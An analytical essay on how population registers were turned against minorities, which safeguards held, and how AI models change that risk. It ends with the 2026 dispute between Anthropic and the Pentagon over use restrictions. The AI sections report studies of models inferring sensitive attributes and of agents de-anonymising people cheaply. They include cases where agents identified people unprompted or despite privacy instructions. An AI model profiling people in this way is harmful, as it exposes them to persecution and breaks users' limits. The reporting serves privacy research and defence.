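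The historical cases suggest a third objection, that officials seldom refused to cooperate. Tammes found no Dutch municipality that sabotaged the registration of Jews, and Bunle volunteered. If human staff provided so little protection, replacing them with AI would not remove much.

This objection is strong where the work is record-keeping. Each clerk handled a small task, often long before anyone was harmed, and could easily think of it as routine. AI would make such work faster and cheaper, but a new principal could usually get it done without AI. Automation would still remove a chance to resist. Only a few officials slipped false entries into the Amsterdam register, and they could do so only because it still needed people to maintain it.

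The objection is weaker for coups. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd can see the harm that obeying would do, so the compliance of clerks is weak evidence of how the soldier will act. Rulers may also avoid giving an order if they expect too many people to disobey it, and this restraint leaves few records. So the prospect of AI replacing human cooperation is more worrying where a principal needs people to use force than where the principal only needs them to keep files.

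Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This would make it harder for one company's leaders, or someone with its AI's secret loyalty, to control all of those systems. But it could also make a supplier's refusal less effective, because a government turned down by one supplier could go to another, just as Vichy could have gone to Bunle.

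## What decides whether a system keeps to its original purpose?

Carmille could stall because his superiors had to wait for his machines. The organisers of the Rwandan genocide faced little delay because identity cards already stated who was Tutsi. The table compares seven systems on features that might explain such differences. The "dangerous attribute" is whatever the new principal used to choose its targets.

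| System | Did it record the dangerous attribute? | Could it locate individuals? | Copies | Work to repurpose | Who could change the rules | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch population register | Congregation, but not descent | Yes, at current addresses | Municipal cards, then a central file of Jews in two copies | Months, with new forms from about 160,000 people | The occupier, by decree | Mayors and registry staff, who cooperated |
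| French census forms, 1941 | Yes | Yes | Forms in Carmille's offices; the Paris police had their own file | Punching about 110,000 forms | The Vichy government | Carmille, who seems to have stalled |
| US census, 1942 | Yes, as race | To the block from counts, by name from the returns | The bureau's returns and a duplicate set of punched cards | Days for the first tables | Congress | The census director; Austin did, Capt did not |
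| Rwandan register and cards | Yes, ethnicity | Yes, through commune records | Commune, prefecture and capital, plus a card on every adult | Almost none | The national government | Commune officials, in principle |
| Afghan databases | Ethnicity or employer, depending on the database | Often | Several databases, plus handheld scanners | Working equipment and skilled staff | The Taliban, once in government | Contractors; one reportedly did |
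| US tax records, 2025 | No, ICE supplied the names | Yes, at last known addresses | The IRS's records, then ICE's extract | About six weeks from request to handover | Congress, and the IRS for its own manual | IRS staff and the courts, who did in part |
| Eurodac | Yes, since it marked people as asylum seekers | Only by matching a fingerprint | A central database | Years of legislation | EU legislators | An authority that checks police requests |

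Leaving out the dangerous attribute did not make a system safe. The Germans collected the missing facts about descent themselves, and ICE brought its own list of names and only wanted addresses. Seltzer and Anderson mention that anti-Tamil rioters in Sri Lanka in 1983 apparently used lists drawn from voting and tax records to find Tamil homes and businesses. A list of names and addresses can be enough to target a group if the names suggest who belongs to it, or if another file supplies the missing fact.

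A shared identification number makes it easier to join two files. *Population registers in different countries* (2019), a survey for the Dutch government by van der Graaf, Boog and colleagues, found that 24 of 36 countries have a universal number for use across public services. Numbers also saved effort long before computers. On the San Carlos reservation in Arizona in the 1880s, the US authorities made every man wear a numbered brass tag. An officer looking for deer poachers could pick them out by walking along a line of men and reading the tags.

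Who could change the rules seems to have mattered more than what the files contained. The German occupiers, the Vichy government, the Rwandan government and the Taliban could all write their own rules. American agencies in 1942 and 2025 could not change the confidentiality laws without Congress. Congress lifted the protection for census returns in 1942, but the tax law still limits what ICE can obtain. An outside rule-maker therefore protects people only while it does not share the new principal's aim.

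Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of these features, and several of the features occur together. For example, a principal who can rewrite the rules can usually also dismiss or punish anyone who refuses.

### Five kinds of safeguard

Seltzer and Anderson group the possible defences against misuse into substantive, methodological, organisational, legal and ethical safeguards. They think few of these give complete protection. But each can make misuse more expensive or politically riskier, and fewer people may be harmed if the safeguards make persecution less efficient.

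A *substantive* safeguard means not collecting or not keeping the dangerous data. It works to some extent against every kind of principal, including an occupying army, because nobody can seize data that does not exist. In 1978, for example, France generally forbade storing computer data on people's racial origins, opinions and union membership.

A new principal can still collect data that is missing from a register. The register's designers also have to guess which details will become dangerous. Race, religion and mother tongue are obvious candidates, but persecutors have sometimes targeted city dwellers, people with advanced education or even everyone who could read.

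*Methodological* safeguards make the data less exact. If the pension town asked only one household in twenty about its congregation, a hostile council that seized the answers would find about 5% of the people it wanted. A statistical office can also swap some answers between households before it releases a file. The totals stay roughly right, but any single record may be wrong. Swapping protects against outsiders who read the published tables or copy a research file, but not against a principal who takes over the office, if the office has kept the original answers. The town also can't swap answers in the pension register, which has to be right about everyone.

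*Organisational* safeguards divide control. At the US Census Bureau, a committee independent of the divisions that produce the data decides on releases that might threaten confidentiality. The Netherlands deliberately kept its post-war population register decentralised. Dividing control should help against a thief or one corrupt office, but the pre-war Dutch register was municipal too, and the occupiers sent the same instructions to every municipality.

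The most elaborate organisational safeguard that Seltzer and Anderson describe comes from a survey on a sensitive subject. The survey's organisers made three files. One held the answers without names, another held identifying details, and a "bridge" file linked the two. They kept the bridge file in a foreign country, where domestic courts could not order anyone to hand it over. A government that seized the two files at home would have no direct way to match people to their answers.

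This could stop a court, a new government or even an occupier, unless the occupier also controlled the other country or could force someone to ask for the file. But unusual answers can identify a person without any bridge, as when a town has only one 94-year-old widow with nine children. The arrangement also suits a survey, which rarely needs to reconnect names and answers, much better than a pension office, which must do so every week. A foreign keeper who answered routine queries all day might not notice when a new council began to ask for a different reason.

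Legal safeguards restrain officials who expect a court or regulator to enforce the law. They can stop an overreaching agency, a company that has bought the data, or a new government that still obeys judges. But the legislature may set them aside in a crisis, as Congress did with census confidentiality in both world wars, and an occupier can ignore them.

Ethical safeguards depend on the staff, so they could in theory hamper any principal who needs the staff's help. The International Statistical Institute adopted a declaration on professional ethics in the 1980s. Roger Jowell, who chaired the committee that developed it, thought its main function was educational. If so, most of its effect has to come before a crisis, while statisticians still have time to argue about what they should refuse to do.

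Leaving data out, blurring it or storing the link abroad can keep working after a new principal has replaced every official, whereas laws and codes need officials who will uphold them. How much this difference matters depends on how the new principal is likely to take control. *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) classifies the ways democracies have broken down since the early nineteenth century. Invasion accounted for 8% to 10% of cases, depending on the dataset. Most of the rest were coups or takeovers by elected incumbents, and incumbents have become the more common threat as coups have declined. An elected incumbent usually inherits the existing courts and civil servants, so legal and ethical safeguards are more likely to hold than they would be against an army.

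### Why the holder decides

The pension ordinance contained nothing about expulsions. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an *incomplete contract* and have a theory of what happens when a gap becomes important.

*Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart's (2017) Nobel lecture in economics, gives the example of a power plant built beside a coal mine. Their owners sign a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter, but the contract doesn't mention it. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to produce but more expensive for the plant to burn. The mine's owner decides which kind to dig, and can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal because the plant has no other supplier nearby.

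The right to decide what a contract leaves open is called *residual control*. Grossman and Hart (1986) argue in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that ownership consists of this right. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a number of copies of a book from a printer and later wants more. If the contract does not provide for a second print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one. The publisher could try to list every right it might one day want in a longer contract, but that would cost too much, so it may do better to buy the press.

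Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, reduce residual control over an asset to the power to exclude others from it. The owner of an insurance company's client list, for example, decides who may use it. This also gives the owner some control over workers who need the list to do their jobs. They will act partly in the owner's interest because the owner can shut them out later. A clerk who keeps the pension register is in the same position after an election, knowing that the new council will decide whether the clerk still has access to the files next year.

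Hart makes an exception for people who are hard to replace. If only the current manager could run the mine, buying it would not be worth much to the power plant, because the manager could still demand a huge salary. So in Hart's theory, holding a system usually, but not always, brings the ability to make it work.

The theory is too optimistic about registers in one respect. Grossman and Hart assume that the parties can renegotiate freely after the unforeseen event, so they reach an efficient outcome whoever owns the asset. Ownership affects how they share the gains and how much each was willing to invest beforehand. The members of the congregation take no part in such a negotiation and probably could not pay the council enough to leave them alone. In discussing a model of managers and investors, Hart acknowledges that bargaining can fail when one side lacks money.

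But the prediction about investment applies well here. If a power plant's owners expect a mine to exploit them, they may choose a site between several mines, even if they then pay more for transport. Afghans who expected the Taliban to get hold of the registers gave false occupations. In both cases, people protect themselves in advance by making the arrangement less useful.

Grossman and Hart argue that even a well-meaning owner cannot commit to interfering only when everyone would benefit. Residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody could specify in advance, so nobody can write an enforceable contract about how the owner will use them.

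### Promises that a ruler can take back

Suppose the pension town foresees the danger and passes a rule against using the register for expulsions. The next council can still repeal the rule. A promise is a *credible commitment* only if the person who makes it will later have reason to keep it, or no power to break it.

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied this problem in seventeenth-century England, where the Crown repeatedly failed to repay its loans on time and lenders had no good way to make it pay. In 1604–5 the Crown raised £111,891 through a "forced loan", nominally for a year, and in December 1609 it still owed £20,363.

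A ruler can win trust by building a reputation for keeping promises, or by accepting constraints that make them hard to break. Reputation works while the ruler cares enough about the future. Suppose a king can either gain 100 by defaulting today or keep his lenders' trust, which is worth 10 a year to him indefinitely. If he discounts at 5% a year, that trust is worth 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200, so he pays his debts. If a war threatens his throne and he discounts at 20%, it is worth only 50, so he defaults.

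North and Weingast find that rulers often defaulted under the strain of major wars. Reputation also failed to restrain a ruler who no longer needed the people he had made promises to. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale.

After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change its agreements. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years, which North and Weingast take as evidence that lenders now believed the government's promises. England was at war with France for most of that time, which increased the government's need to borrow but does not explain why people were willing to lend.

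Parliament held the veto and represented wealth holders, so it had its own reasons to stop the king from cheating the lenders. A minority listed in a population register often has no such ally. In 1942 Congress gave the census director what he asked for. A rule that requires the consent of others, whether one person or several, therefore protects people only to the extent that those others have reasons to refuse.

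Binding a future council can also block beneficial uses. A rule strict enough to stop an expulsion might also stop the council from looking for frail residents in a flood. South Africa's new government could not have used the old registration system to pay child grants so quickly if its predecessors had managed to restrict the system to their own purposes.

### Small risks over a long life

A safeguard has to last as long as the data does. If the chance of capture in any one year is *h*, the chance of getting through that year safely is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *T* years in a row is (1 − *h*)^*T*. The chance of at least one capture in that time is

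1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

If we assume a 1% risk of capture each year, the chance of capture within 50 years is about 39%. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.2% lowers that chance to about 10%. Deleting a record after ten years also lowers its risk to about 10%, even if the yearly risk stays at 1%.

Extra copies add to the risk in the same way as extra years. If five offices each hold the whole register and each faces an independent 0.2% risk per year, the chance that at least one copy is captured within 50 years is again about 39%. The risks are not independent if one government controls all five offices, since a single coup could capture all of them.

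These rates are only illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured how often new principals capture registers. Data on political regimes give a very rough idea of how often the opportunity arises. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) records the start and end of more than 1,900 regimes. Between 1880 and the First World War, 1% to 5% of regimes broke down each year.

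Those figures can't be used as *h*. Djuve and colleagues define a regime by its rules for choosing leaders, so they count extending the vote from men to all adults as a change of regime. Many new regimes also have no wish to persecute anyone on a register. But capture can also happen without a change of regime, as it did in the United States in 1942.

The formula also assumes a constant risk, which is unrealistic. About 20% of regimes broke down in the single year 1848. Countries differ too. Sweden has had seven regimes since the French Revolution, while the average regime in Bolivia has lasted only four and a half years, as Djuve, Knutsen and Wig write in *Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?*

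The risk can change greatly even within one country. Good Authority, a political science website, published estimates of the yearly risk that American democracy would break down. They fell from almost 1 in 25 at times in the nineteenth century to less than 1 in 3,000 by 2016. If the yearly risk stayed constant for 50 years, a breakdown would be 87% likely at 1 in 25 and less than 2% likely at 1 in 3,000. The 2016 estimate is ten years old and depends on what the model includes.

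When the risk of capture varies from year to year, the chance of staying safe over the whole period is the product of each year's chance. Suppose a register has 49 quiet years with a risk of 0.2% each and one crisis year with a risk of 20%. The chance of capture is then about 27%, and most of it comes from the crisis. A keeper who saw the crisis coming and deleted the dangerous records in time could avoid most of that risk.

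Crises are hard to recognise in advance. The same model put the risk in Germany in 1932, the year before Hitler took power, at 78 times the American figure for 2016, but still at less than 3%.

A register can be worth building even if there is a substantial chance that it will be captured. Using it to pay pensions for fifty years does a great deal of good, and a new principal may be able to get the same information elsewhere. Seltzer and Anderson cite research on the Soviet Union that found officials had used census records to target minorities. By 1937, however, Stalin apparently relied on other systems for information about individuals and used the census mainly to evaluate policies. Stricter protection of the census returns at that point would probably have saved few people.

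### The systems that held

Almost all the evidence so far comes from systems that someone misused or tried to misuse, which makes it hard to say which features caused the trouble. Suppose later principals captured eight of 160 detailed registers and two of 40 sparse ones, a rate of 5% in both groups. A historian who studied only the ten captures would find that 80% of them involved detailed registers, and might wrongly blame the detail.

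Treisman makes a similar complaint about warnings that democracy is collapsing, which tend to draw on a few selected cases such as Weimar Germany.

The long-running Nordic registers are an obvious comparison, but researchers seldom study them as systems that kept to their purpose. They are detailed. When Van der Graaf and colleagues asked countries which of 22 personal details their registers held, Finland's held 18, Norway's 17, and Sweden's and the Netherlands' 16 each. This count doesn't measure how dangerous the details are, and it describes registers in 2019 rather than 1940. Still, it suggests that a country can keep a detailed register for a long time without a disaster.

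A system that has kept to its original purpose may have had good safeguards or good luck. Sweden's population register has hardly been tested, because the country has had so few changes of regime. Norway and Denmark are more informative, because Germany invaded both in 1940. Nobody registered the Jews in Denmark, where most of them survived. In Norway, the head of the statistical office proposed collecting more data. The difference could come from the registers, the officials or German policy, and two countries are too few to tell which.

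Taiwan and South Korea might also be useful cases. Both kept registration systems that Japan had set up during its rule, and both then had authoritarian governments for decades. Researchers used the systems to study family planning programmes. In 2001, Seltzer and Anderson listed the possible use of these systems for repression as a question for future research.

A fair comparison would start with all the registers that existed at some date, such as 1930, whatever happened to them later. Researchers would use documents from before any crisis to record what each register contained, how many copies there were and who could change its rules. They would then note whether a hostile principal ever gained control. Without this step, a register that was never in danger would count as a success for its safeguards. Data like those of Djuve and colleagues could supply many of the dates, though researchers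 would still have to judge which new regimes were hostile, and to whom.

They would also need to find out what each hostile principal did with the register, and how well it managed where the register was poor or missing. Failed attempts would matter as much as successful ones but would be the hardest to find, because an official who quietly lost a request had good reason not to record it.

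## How does an AI model differ from a register?

Researchers cannot yet run such a comparison on general-purpose AI models, which have been in wide use for only a few years. Until they can, the history of registers is useful for judging the risk from models only where models resemble registers.

### No single mandate

The pension register had one authorised purpose, so residents could tell when the council went beyond it. Suppose the council also pays for a general-purpose language model, which staff use to draft letters, translate forms and summarise residents' complaints. A new council then uses it to read ten years of complaints and guess which congregation each writer belongs to. This is technically much like summarising them, and the earlier council did not adopt the model for a specific purpose that would rule it out.

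Asking whether a use falls outside the mandate therefore doesn't help much with such a model, so we have to ask what uses its builders would have refused. Developers publish usage policies, so this is often easier to establish than it was for the pension ordinance. But unlike a mandate, which authorises one purpose, a usage policy usually allows anything its drafters did not think to forbid.

Designers could try to build a narrow purpose into the software. Kornweitz discusses two legal scholars' proposal that police prediction systems pause when a new use might be incompatible with the original one, and wait for a person to decide. Kornweitz replies that a pause can also harm people, for example those who can't get documents until the system processes their data. The proposal would also be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because so many of the requests it receives are new uses.

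### Inferring what nobody recorded

An official can retrieve from a register only what someone recorded in it, while a model can estimate a missing attribute from other facts that tend to go with it. Statisticians made such estimates long before language models existed, but mostly from structured data such as film ratings. Language models can make them from ordinary writing and photographs.

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that two models could reliably identify forum users' political alignment, even from discussions that were not explicitly political. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) tested a system that gathers a person's posts and builds a profile from them, running it with six language models on Reddit and Twitter accounts and one artificial dataset. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson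 and colleagues, 2026) put the accuracy of that system's inferences at 85% to 92%.

People do not have to publish anything to be exposed in this way. Bot Mutiny's *Harvard Study Reveals AI Smartphone Privacy Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment in which 465 people installed an app that sent photos, calendars, contacts and location data from their phones to a language model. The model often correctly guessed sensitive facts, such as health conditions and political beliefs, about the users and people they knew, though some of its guesses were wrong.

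There is less evidence on how models compare with people at this task. In *IP-Dialog* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models, beat human annotators at inferring people's attributes from 100 dialogues. But the dialogues were artificial, so their clues may have been easier for a model to find than those in real conversations.

Telling a model to be discreet helps only partly. *InferPriv* (2026) tested AI assistants that knew personal details about a user and wrote messages on the user's behalf. In one set of tests, an assistant instructed to protect privacy never stated a sensitive attribute outright, but someone could still infer the attribute from its messages in 21% to 25% of cases.

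*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reports a defence that cut open-source models' accuracy at inferring attributes from real Reddit posts to below 5%. Only part of the method works against closed models, and it reduced their accuracy less. Whoever controls the text also has to apply the method, so it is little use for posts that others have already copied.

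### Making a list on demand

Re-identification means working out who an anonymous record or account belongs to. Researchers showed decades ago that postcode, birth date and sex are enough to single out most Americans. In practice most people were safe, because matching scattered records took either well-structured data or many hours of skilled work. AI agents, models that can search the web and carry out many steps on their own, have made that matching much easier.

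Lermen and colleagues tested an agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked the agent to identify each person. It named 226 of them (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

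In a larger test, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They had the method answer only above a confidence threshold, set so that 99% of its answers would be right. It found 45% of these people's accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method.

The researchers acknowledge that people who link their accounts in public are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide. They also tried to identify 33 scientists who really were anonymous, using a set of partly redacted interviews, and identified nine. They had to judge these matches by hand, so that figure is less certain.

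*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI agent with professional investigators. The details appear in 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Three investigators and the agent answered 88 questions about seven consenting volunteers. The investigators could use their usual tools, including AI. They averaged 55% after about four hours, at a cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16, and 78% for $70.

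Seven volunteers is a small sample, and the investigators could not interview anyone or visit an address. But the difference in cost is large enough that it would matter even if the true difference were half as big.

The team also made longer dossiers on about 140 people, at roughly $100 each, and 89 of them read and assessed their own. They rated the dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and their median estimate was that a person would have needed 30 hours to do the same work. But 97% of them found at least one mistake, and one dossier mistook a family cat's Facebook account for that of the volunteer's sister.

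These experiments tested whether a given person or account could be identified and what could be learned about them, whereas a persecutor wants to find the members of one group within a population. The agent could list them by investigating everyone in turn. If the cost grew in proportion to the number of people, investigating a million residents would cost about $16 million with the agent and $284 million with investigators, who would need about two thousand working years. Many residents would be harder to research than the volunteers, but a persecutor would need to answer only one question about each.

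Companies are starting to sell this kind of search. According to Lacsina, in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, the facial recognition company Clearview is testing a tool that uses a person's face to find their possible addresses, employers, associates and social media accounts. Agents may also link records when nobody wants them to. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that agents sometimes identified people during harmless tasks without being asked.

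### Leaving the sensitive item out

The strongest historical safeguard was to leave the dangerous attribute out of the register. A new principal then had to get it some other way, as the Germans did with forms in 1941, and each form gave someone a chance to lie or refuse. If a model infers the attribute, nobody has to fill in a form, and the police may arrive before people learn that an official has classified them.

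Biega (2023), in *Data Repurposing through Compatibility*, argues that the compatibility test in the EU's GDPR should cover sensitive categories, such as religion, that someone could predict from the data as well as those it records, and should assess whether the new use would make the predictions more accurate. If the members of a congregation live in the same few streets and share a handful of surnames, someone could still predict their religion from the pension register even without the congregation column. To test such predictions properly, assessors would need some people to volunteer their true religion.

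False entries, like the occupations some Afghans gave, may also protect people less than they used to. One volunteer in the study by Paleka and colleagues planted false details online, including a wrong birth year and a fictional girlfriend. According to 爱范儿, the agent wrote in its dossier that the person was deliberately obscuring the facts, and checking the girlfriend added only about 5% to the cost.

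That was one person, and false information does help in larger tests. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) asked models to identify the speakers in 822 artificial interviews based on real people. Replacing the identifying details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy. Masking names and other specific terms reduced it much less. In a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify, at least one model still identified the speaker in 85% after masking.

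Leaving the item out of the register is still worthwhile. Reading a recorded attribute costs almost nothing and the entry is usually right, while inferring it costs money for each person and produces mistakes. The experiments also relied on what people had written online or kept on their phones. None tried to infer religion or ethnicity from an ordinary civil register, and a model would have much less data on a pensioner who has never posted anything.

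### How many people would a classifier wrongly flag?

Suppose a new government wants to find the members of a group that makes up 1% of a population of 1,000,000. It has a classifier, a model that sorts people into members and non-members, which flags 90% of the members and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
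| Others | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 58,500 people flagged, 9,000 are members, or about 15%. The classifier classifies most people correctly, but there are 99 non-members for every member, so even a small error rate among non-members accounts for most of the flags. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.9% of non-members.

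The result depends heavily on where someone uses the classifier. In a district of 1,000 people where 30% are members, it would flag 270 members and 35 others, so 89% of the flags would be correct. The government could use a table of small-area counts to find such districts. Mesodata and a mediocre classifier are therefore more dangerous together than either is alone.

A model can also make fewer errors by answering only when it is confident, but it then misses more people. Lermen and colleagues estimate that when only one in 10,000 of the people they search for has a matching profile, their method could still find 9% of those matches with 90% of its answers correct. Their sample is too small to establish this, because the method could return a false match for only about one in a million people who have no matching profile, and the researchers tested about 5,000 such people. If it returned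 a false match for one in 10,000 instead, fewer than a tenth of its answers would be correct.

A persecutor may not mind a list that is 85% wrong. The flagged people are about 6% of the population and include 90% of the target group, so the police would have about one-seventeenth as many homes to visit. Informers or documents could then help them decide whom to take. The errors mostly harm the people wrongly flagged, and if those people have no court to turn to, the government has little reason to care. Their fear may even help the government, because people who worry about being mistaken for members of the group will avoid actual members.

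Some persecutors do want accuracy, because wrongful arrests waste police time and may turn the government's own supporters against it. An official as strict about forms as Lentz would probably still check people's papers, using a classifier to decide whose to check first.

A court has to decide about one person at a time. If the classifier's flag is the only evidence, it falls far short of any ordinary standard of proof, because there is about an 85% chance that the person is not a member. This protection is incomplete, since a judge might allow the police to use the flags as leads, and most people on the list would never know they had anything to challenge.

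Courts may also object to the way a government compiled information, even if the information is accurate. Paleka and colleagues point to a 2014 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice made Google remove an old newspaper notice about a man's debt from its search results, although the notice was public. In the United States, courts have treated the long-term collection of a person's observable movements as a search subject to constitutional limits. Both approaches rest on the idea that many harmless facts can reveal a great deal when combined.

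### Withdrawing access

A hosted model is safer than a register mainly because its developer can cut off access. Once the Germans had the Dutch register, nobody abroad could disable it. If the pension town's new council relies on a hosted model, the developer can close the council's account, and the council loses the model that day.

The developer first has to notice the misuse. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about this, because much of the work looks like ordinary summarising, searching and ranking. A model may also find a person's name before refusing to give it. When Wen and Li instructed models to protect privacy, the share of interviews in which they named the right person fell from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it while searching, so anyone who could see the search results would not need the model to state it.

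The council may have other models to choose from. Two of the five best systems that Wen and Li tested used open-weight models, and an organisation that runs its own copy of the weights has no account for the developer to close. Closing an account also does not undo what the council has already done with it. If the model has produced a list of the congregation's members, the council has that list on its computers, and the developer cannot recall it, just as the old council could not recall a stolen register.

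### Where the comparison breaks down

The pension register can give a clerk the current address of everyone over seventy, while a model with no access to records or the web could not do this for even one street. A model does hold some knowledge about individuals, though. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, without searching the web, named the writers of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the model must have recognised the reviewers from their other writing.

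The ability varied greatly between models. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached only 5.4% on the same reviews, according to 一水 (2026), *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*, a Chinese report on the study. The ability also depended on how much the person had written. Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of fewer than 2% of texts by people it labelled as completely unknown, a group that presumably includes most residents of an ordinary town. For people who have written a lot, Desai and colleagues note that deleting their posts does not remove what existing models have learned from them.

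A model also needs data and computing power before anyone can use it on a population. Someone has to supply the complaints, photographs or tax files, and pay for the computing used to examine each person. A government that wants to find people at home still needs their addresses, and the best source is usually a register. So the old safeguards on registers still matter, and models make it more important to restrict who can obtain the files, because a principal who gets them can now learn more from them with fewer clerks.

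A general-purpose model has many good uses that a narrow mandate would forbid, and some of them involve the same inferences a persecutor would want. Kornweitz describes a study of an American algorithm that scored patients' health risks without using race as a variable. When researchers included race in their analysis, they found that the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients, because it estimated patients' needs from past spending on their care. A rule against linking patients to their race would have protected them from some misuse, but it would also have kept this bias hidden.

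Even people who have seen what an agent can find out about them do not all want such profiling banned. In the study by Paleka and colleagues, 42% of participants thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% thought they should usually help. Tracing a missing relative or checking whether a prospective business partner is a fraud requires much the same research as finding a dissident. A town that limited its model to pension letters would be safer from a hostile council, but could no longer use it to translate forms for residents who cannot read them.

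## Can a developer's restrictions bind a powerful customer?

If the pension town limits its model to pension letters, the next council can lift the limit. The council can't itself lift a restriction imposed by the model's developer, but it can look for another developer. A national government can also put pressure on the developer it has. In 2026 the US Department of Defense put pressure on Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and also looked for other developers.

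### The contracts and the two remaining restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies in March 2025. That July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

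The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow certain values, software monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy forbids certain uses. Claude Gov had less protection. Its monitoring software only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. Its usage policy also allowed more uses, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis.

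The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software chooses and attacks targets by itself. These restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce the policy. The Pentagon did not treat the restrictions as a danger at first, and gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

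In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every contract through which the department buys AI services.

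The same administration that signed the agreement in July 2025 wanted its restrictions removed that autumn, so a developer can face pressure to lift a use restriction even without a change in who controls the customer.

### The argument over "any lawful use"

The government argued that elected officials should decide how the military uses a lawful capability, because they answer to voters and courts and a company's executives do not. If the law permits too much surveillance, Congress can change it. When he announced the break with Anthropic, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

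It also argued that a supplier able to block tasks is a risk in itself. Terms like "mass surveillance" are vague, and someone has to decide whether searching a particular set of phone records counts. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

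Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects this complaint with media reports about the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. A commander might still reasonably worry about how Anthropic would respond to the next operation.

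Thayer (2026) makes this part of the government's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty that arises when a "mission-critical AI vendor" keeps control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic had a different reason for each restriction. On surveillance, it argued that AI enables things that "existing law was not written to address". The cheap dossiers in the study by Paleka and colleagues are an example. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

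Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The government's argument about democracy is strong against a company that wants to direct military policy. It is weaker against one that only refuses to sell its product for a certain purpose, because the government can buy from someone else or persuade Congress to compel the sale. But once the military has built a model into its systems, a refusal in the middle of an operation could do much more harm than a refusal to sign a contract.

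A contract that allows "any lawful use" may let a government customer widen its own permission, because the government's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful. The IRS, for example, changed its reading of the tax law by editing a manual. In classified work, a court may never review the lawyers' decision.

Anthropic's stated reason for the weapons restriction disappears if models become reliable enough to choose targets. But its surveillance argument gets stronger as models improve, unless legislators update the law.

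### From the ultimatum to the blacklisting

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut the company off from the government and its partners.

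He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that this would have meant treating the company as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to the military. He made the designation formal on 3 March. The next day, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and commented that "we are very close here".

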